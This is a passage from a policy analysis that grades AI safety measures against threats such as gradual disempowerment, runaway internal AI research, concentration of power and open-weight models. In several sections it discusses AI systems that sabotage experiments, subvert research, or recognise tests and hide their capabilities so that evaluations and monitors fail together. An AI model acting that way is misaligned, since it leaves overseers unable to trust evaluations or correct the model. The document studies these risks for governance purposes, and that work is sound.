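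The defence of vague wording is stronger outside the summits. Within two years of the Seoul pledge on frameworks, legislators in California and New York had made similar documents compulsory. The pledge may not have caused this, but it gave legislators a practice that companies had already accepted and could hardly call impossible. The next summit, in Geneva in 2027, could copy the easiest part of the ozone precedent by setting a date for an exact text and naming the officials who must write it.

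## Threats that the shared measures leave uncovered

Exact wording would make the shared measures easier to enforce, but it would not make them cover more threats. The table below collects the grades from the sections on the six measures. Published frameworks and registration have separate rows because their grades differ on concentration of power.

| Measure | Deliberate misuse | Accident | Active loss of control | Gradual loss of control | Runaway AI research | Concentration of power |
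|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Informs | Misses | Informs | Misses | Informs | Misses |
| Thresholds and red lines | Prevents | Misses | Prevents | Misses | Prevents | Misses |
| Published frameworks | Informs | Misses | Informs | Misses | Informs | Misses |
| Registration | Informs | Misses | Informs | Misses | Informs | Informs |
| Incident reporting | Informs | Informs | Informs | Misses | Misses | Misses |
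| Safety cases | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Misses | Prevents | Misses |
| Verification | Informs | Misses | Informs | Misses | Informs | Informs |

Every measure at least partly addresses deliberate misuse and active loss of control, but none addresses gradual loss of control. Concentration of power gets two "informs" grades. Coverage of accidents is also thin, but this matters less because rules on medical devices, aircraft and other products already apply to many ordinary malfunctions.

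The runaway research column looks well covered because five of its six grades are based on the assumption that the measure applies to models a company uses only internally. If the measures applied only at public release, verification alone would still cover this threat, and it would need a treaty that doesn't exist.

### Gradual loss of control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give two reasons why economies and states mostly serve people: people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people's work. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes needs them to be healthy and educated enough to earn. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order.

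AI could remove the second reason without anyone intending it. A firm whose managers choose every supplier may lose to a competitor whose AI chooses faster, and a state that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this competitive pressure is enough to remove it, even without a hostile AI system or a sudden jump in capabilities.

Nothing in this process triggers the six measures. Testers look for dangerous abilities, registrars record large training runs, and investigators respond to incidents, but here each model may be harmless and do what its user asked. Suppose the officials in a ministry check every draft regulation today, and each year the share they check falls to 92% of the previous year's. After 15 years they check 29%. The share never falls by more than eight percentage points in a year, so a rule against sudden changes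 would never apply. A rule that officials must check at least half would apply in the ninth year, but the ministry would have to impose it on itself, because the thresholds in the consensus documents mostly bind developers, who don't know how a ministry organises its work.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that this kind of harm comes from many AI systems interacting across society. Much of the risk management therefore has to happen downstream, by guiding how society adopts AI and protecting people's ability to meet their needs. This work would fall to labour ministries, tax authorities and courts, which have had little part in writing the consensus documents.

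Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with measurement, such as tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. But the remedies can create new problems. If AI took most jobs and the state paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

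Their forecast rests on argument and analogy more than on data. One analogy is with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, since it has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues, although its democracy was already well established when the oil money arrived. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two scenarios of this kind and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a good objection to the extreme outcome, in which people can no longer influence anything, but it matters less for the early stages. A ministry could lose the staff who know how to write regulations even if AI stopped improving.

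### Runaway research and internal deployment

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and possibly only internally, because selling access to a model would help competitors catch up. Safety measures that begin at public release would not apply to a system that is never released.

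Internal models also tend to have fewer restrictions. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their research. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal system may also be able to read the company's code, change experimental software and start training runs.

Developers have published some figures on how much of their research is done by AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) attributed over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 to Claude. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that does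 well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

These figures are all self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Companies raising money may also gain from sounding far ahead. A model could write nearly all of a company's code while people still chose every experiment, so the 26% is better evidence about runaway research than the 80%. Even so, if Anthropic used the same method throughout, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months would be hard to explain by optimistic ratings alone.

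Whether automating AI research is dangerous depends on how well people can oversee it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Suppose a company's engineers can properly check 1,000 code changes a week, and its AI systems write 800. If that output doubled every four months, within six weeks it would exceed what the engineers can check. After a year, the systems would write 6,400 changes a week, and the engineers could check only about 16% of them.

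Automation could also narrow the gap. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave detailed logs, that a company can monitor them more continuously than human staff would accept, and that AI could help people build better oversight tools. In the example, AI reviewers could check the other 84%, but the company would have to know that they are reliable. Casper and Mindermann identify this as a core research gap, because nobody has verified that the overseeing AI systems behave as intended.

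Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to track all this. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for some of them, such as how often AI systems subvert the research process and how much companies rely on AI for high-stakes decisions. But reporting a metric doesn't limit anything unless a threshold is set. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic has reported several such metrics without proposing values that would trigger limits. The paper also identifies a gap in one of the tests that Chan and colleagues recommend, in which a company checks whether its oversight systems would catch an AI system that sabotages experiments. The test mostly covers automated oversight, so a company could pass it even if none of its staff still understood the research.

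The laws reach internal models only partly. Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses:

- **Scope.** California and New York regulate models that a company uses "extensively" inside, but neither law defines the word. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has no way to enforce its rules on a system that never leaves the company.
- **Timing.** Assessments describe a model at one moment, while a company can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time. A model that changes every week would go through about 13 versions between two quarterly summaries.
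- **Information.** Customers, journalists and competitors notice problems with a public model. For an internal one, regulators depend on what the company tells them.

Most of the obligations on AI begin when a model goes on sale, whereas nuclear and drug regulators start watching before the public is exposed. American nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before they test a medicine on people.

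### Concentration of power

Internal deployment also affects who controls AI. Stix and colleagues write that a company might give its best model to all employees, to selected teams, or only to a few leaders. The last option limits the risk of leaks, but almost nobody else would know what the leaders use the model for. Chan and colleagues add that a company with far fewer human researchers would have fewer people who could object to a dangerous decision.

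xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides a small example. Stix and colleagues cite reports, apparently confirmed by an xAI engineer, that the hidden instructions for the company's chatbot Grok 3 at one point told it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users found out because the chatbot was public. A model that advised only the leaders of a company or government could have similar instructions for years without the public finding out. None of the six measures would clearly have caught the Grok instructions, because slanted advice is neither a dangerous capability nor a reportable incident.

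Most of the measures rely on powerful actors to report on themselves. Even when outsiders check, an obedient model can pass. Registration and verification rate higher because they give information to someone with different interests, such as a government watching a company or a foreign government watching a rival. That advantage would largely disappear if a company and its government worked together to seize power.

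The traditional checks on government power lie outside AI safety, in courts, parliaments, a free press and officials who refuse illegal orders. Kulveit and colleagues explain how AI could weaken the check that officials provide. Security forces come from the population, which limits how badly a ruler can mistreat it, and replacing them with AI systems would remove that limit. Governments are unlikely to write a text that treats governments as the threat. Scientists have more freedom to do so, but Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that better tools for managing risk do little to create checks on power.

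### Open-weight models and absent developers

Two further gaps affect several columns. The first concerns open-weight models. If a closed model turns out to help criminals, its developer can quickly add a filter, block accounts or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot change or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. An incident report can still warn potential victims, but a safety case would have to cover every modification anyone might later make.

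Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. OpenAI restricted the full hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers in September 2026. If the estimate holds for hacking, a comparable model would become available for anyone to download between December 2026 and September 2027. The estimate comes from common benchmarks, so the real delay for a particular skill might be longer. Either way, OpenAI's restriction gives defenders time to repair their software but does not remove the threat.

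Developers can make open-weight models somewhat safer before release. In research that Casper and Mindermann cite, filtering text about biological hazards out of the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as methods applied after training. The main alternative is to train a finished model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but the effect lasts for only a few hundred steps of deliberate retraining. Developers have to filter the data before training, so a test shortly before release comes too late for them to do this. Developers also rarely test what a model could do after someone has retrained it for harm.

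Banning open-weight models would worsen the concentration of power, the threat in the last column of the table, by leaving the most capable AI in the hands of a few companies. Casper and Mindermann count the distribution of power among the benefits of open-weight models, along with easier safety research.

The second gap is that the measures don't cover every developer. The Seoul commitments bind only the companies that signed them, and New York's duty to publish a framework exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. The effect of this gap depends on the threat. Suppose ten developers have equal numbers of customers and nine adopt good safeguards. Accidents might fall by up to 90%, because nine in ten customers would use the safer models, but misuse might hardly fall at all, because a criminal can choose the tenth developer. The risk of active loss of control might also hardly fall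 if a single escaped system could do the damage.

### When layers fail together

The columns for misuse and active loss of control each contain seven grades, which suggests that a threat would have to get past seven barriers. Stix and colleagues recommend this kind of layering and compare it to slices of Swiss cheese. The slices cover each other's holes only if the holes are in different places.

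Suppose three safety layers each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. If a single cause is behind every failure, they all fail together 10% of the time, and the second and third layers add nothing. Reality is usually somewhere in between. Reliability engineers use a number called the beta factor for the share of each layer's failures that comes from a cause common to all layers. If β is that share and p is the 10% failure rate, the chance that all three fail is

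βp + (1 − βp) × q³, where q = (1 − β)p / (1 − βp).

The first term is the shared failure. The second is the chance that the layers fail separately at the same time.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | All three layers fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% |

Even if only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the combined system fails about ten times as often as multiplying the layers' failure rates would predict. A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the system's failure rate only from about 1.07% to 1.01%.

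A misleading evaluation is the most obvious single cause that could make several of the shared measures fail together. A developer compares test results with its threshold, describes the tests in its framework and relies on the same results in its safety case. A verification agreement may check only that the developer ran the agreed tests. All of these can fail if a model recognises the tests and hides what it can do, or if the testers overlook a way of using it. Using one AI model to test, monitor and review another adds a second common cause, because models from the same developer may share a flaw.

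Registration and incident reporting depend less on evaluations, because a register can rely on the amount of computation and an incident is visible without any test. But neither prevents harm by itself. The two measures marked "prevents" in the misuse column, thresholds and safety cases, depend heavily on evaluations.

If the layers share a weakness, reducing that weakness improves all of them, so better tests are worth more than their single row in the table suggests. Nobody knows the value of β for AI, but a developer could estimate it by reviewing past failures and counting how many traced back to the same missed test.

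### Societal resilience

The 2026 documents acknowledge that prevention has gaps. Casper and Mindermann add societal resilience to the Singapore Consensus as a fourth pillar, beside risk assessment, development and control, because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. This pillar is meant to prepare society for AI failures that prevention does not stop.

Bengio and colleagues devote a chapter to resilience and divide it into four functions. For an AI-assisted biological attack, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences (resist). Health services can detect an outbreak early and quarantine people (absorb), then draw on stockpiled vaccines (recover). Governments can strengthen international biosecurity rules afterwards (adapt). The functions depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports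 reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because staff could not get to work by road or rail.

Resilience helps most with the two problems just described. A DNA company that screens orders can stop an attacker whether they used a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. Its screening also doesn't depend on the developer's tests, so it is a separate layer. In the earlier calculation, a fourth layer that failed half the time but shared no weakness with the others would cut the combined failure rate from 1.07% to about 0.54%. A layer that worked 90% of the time but shared their weakness would reduce the rate by far less.

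There is little evidence yet on how well resilience measures work against AI risks, and Bengio and colleagues take their examples from other fields. Funding is also scarce because the benefits are spread across society, so no single company gains enough to pay for the measures. The chapter lists $50 million from OpenAI for projects such as AI literacy, $10 million from Anthropic for research on economic effects, and up to £4 million in grants from the UK AI Security Institute. The total is about $65 million, roughly one eight-thousandth of the $500 billion that companies have pledged to OpenAI's Stargate data centres over four years. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion is far larger, but it also covers other causes, and it is unclear how much will go to resilience.

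Resilience measures protect much less against gradual loss of control. For the labour market, Bengio and colleagues mention monitoring which occupations are at risk, unemployment insurance and retraining. These would help people through the change but wouldn't preserve their influence over institutions. Some of the suggestions could speed up the transfer of influence to AI. The chapter cites research on how AI could strengthen government functions when human capacity is overwhelmed, but an overworked ministry that adopted AI would be taking one of the steps that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. The chapter also warns that AI systems that analyse large amounts of data for a government could enable surveillance and social control.

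Casper and Mindermann address gradual loss of control more directly. They want researchers to study how to keep meaningful human control over institutions, and to design markets, reputation systems and contracts for AI agents so that competition between them doesn't push people aside. They are unsure whether existing institutions can adapt fast enough. On internal deployment, they note that developers use their most capable models first "without external oversight", and they ask for metrics of research automation in addition to the system for alerting outside authorities. An alert would count as "informs". They don't propose letting an authority stop internal use.

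These gaps remain even though people who know the threats well contributed to the documents. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, were in the writing group of the 2026 Report, as was Charlotte Stix, and Alan Chan contributed to the 2026 Singapore text. But the Report is an evidence review and the Singapore text is a research agenda, so neither can commit governments or companies to anything.

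### Measures that do not recur

Several other measures would cover some of the thin columns, but they rarely appear in the consensus documents as firm requests.

| Measure | Where it would help most | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on development | Runaway AI research | The leading developers and countries give up the most |
| Checks on internal use | Runaway AI research, concentration of power | Companies would have to reveal their most valuable secrets |
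| Whistleblower protection | Runaway AI research, concentration of power | Staff know trade secrets and sometimes state secrets |
| Liability | Accidents, some misuse | Developers would pay, and legal systems differ |

Of the measures missing from the documents, limits on development are the closest to what they already include. Some red lines imply such limits, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised not to develop models with intolerable risks. A general limit, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a minimum level of human involvement in AI research, would apply before anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous, so it would work even if safety tests were wrong. But those in the lead would lose their advantage at once, in order to prevent a catastrophe that might never have happened. Countries also disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is,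 and each would need proof that the others had stopped, which is why proposals for a verified halt depend on inspections.

Stix and colleagues have the most detailed proposal for checks on internal use. Before using an advanced model internally, a company would test whether it covertly pursues its own goals. Written rules would determine who may use the model and for what. An oversight board would supervise these decisions, and a technical team would monitor what happens. The company would tell selected government agencies about the model's capabilities and test results, and agree emergency plans with them. A board with the power to refuse could prevent runaway research, but it would be a weak check on a chief executive who appoints and dismisses its members. Governments also have mixed motives, because an agency that learns about a powerful secret model may want to use it.

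Whistleblowers can supply information that no company would report about itself. An engineer who sees that nobody checks the AI's research any more, or that the chief executive has a private version of the model, could tell an official. California's SB 53 protects some employees who do this. New York's RAISE Act had no such protection when Kwon and Casper compared the laws in January 2026. Protection costs little, and each country can pass its own law without a treaty, which may be one reason international documents seldom ask for it. International cases are harder, because few governments would protect an employee who told a foreign inspector about a project with military uses.

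Liability would make developers pay for the harm they cause. Bengio and colleagues write that developers currently bear only part of the potential cost of AI risks, and list liability and insurance among the ways to change that. Liability works well for accidents such as an AI system inventing a patient's test result, where a court can identify the patient, the hospital and the developer. It is weak against catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the expected payment is only $10 million. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem if insurers could estimate the risk. Liability would do nothing about gradual loss of control, where no single defendant is responsible.

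None of the four measures would stop a ministry from handing over its work to AI step by step. Governments could prevent this themselves, for example by requiring that officials be able to explain and overrule the decisions that AI systems make. This is hard because each ministry saves money by delegating, and the harm appears only years later, when it can no longer do the work without AI.
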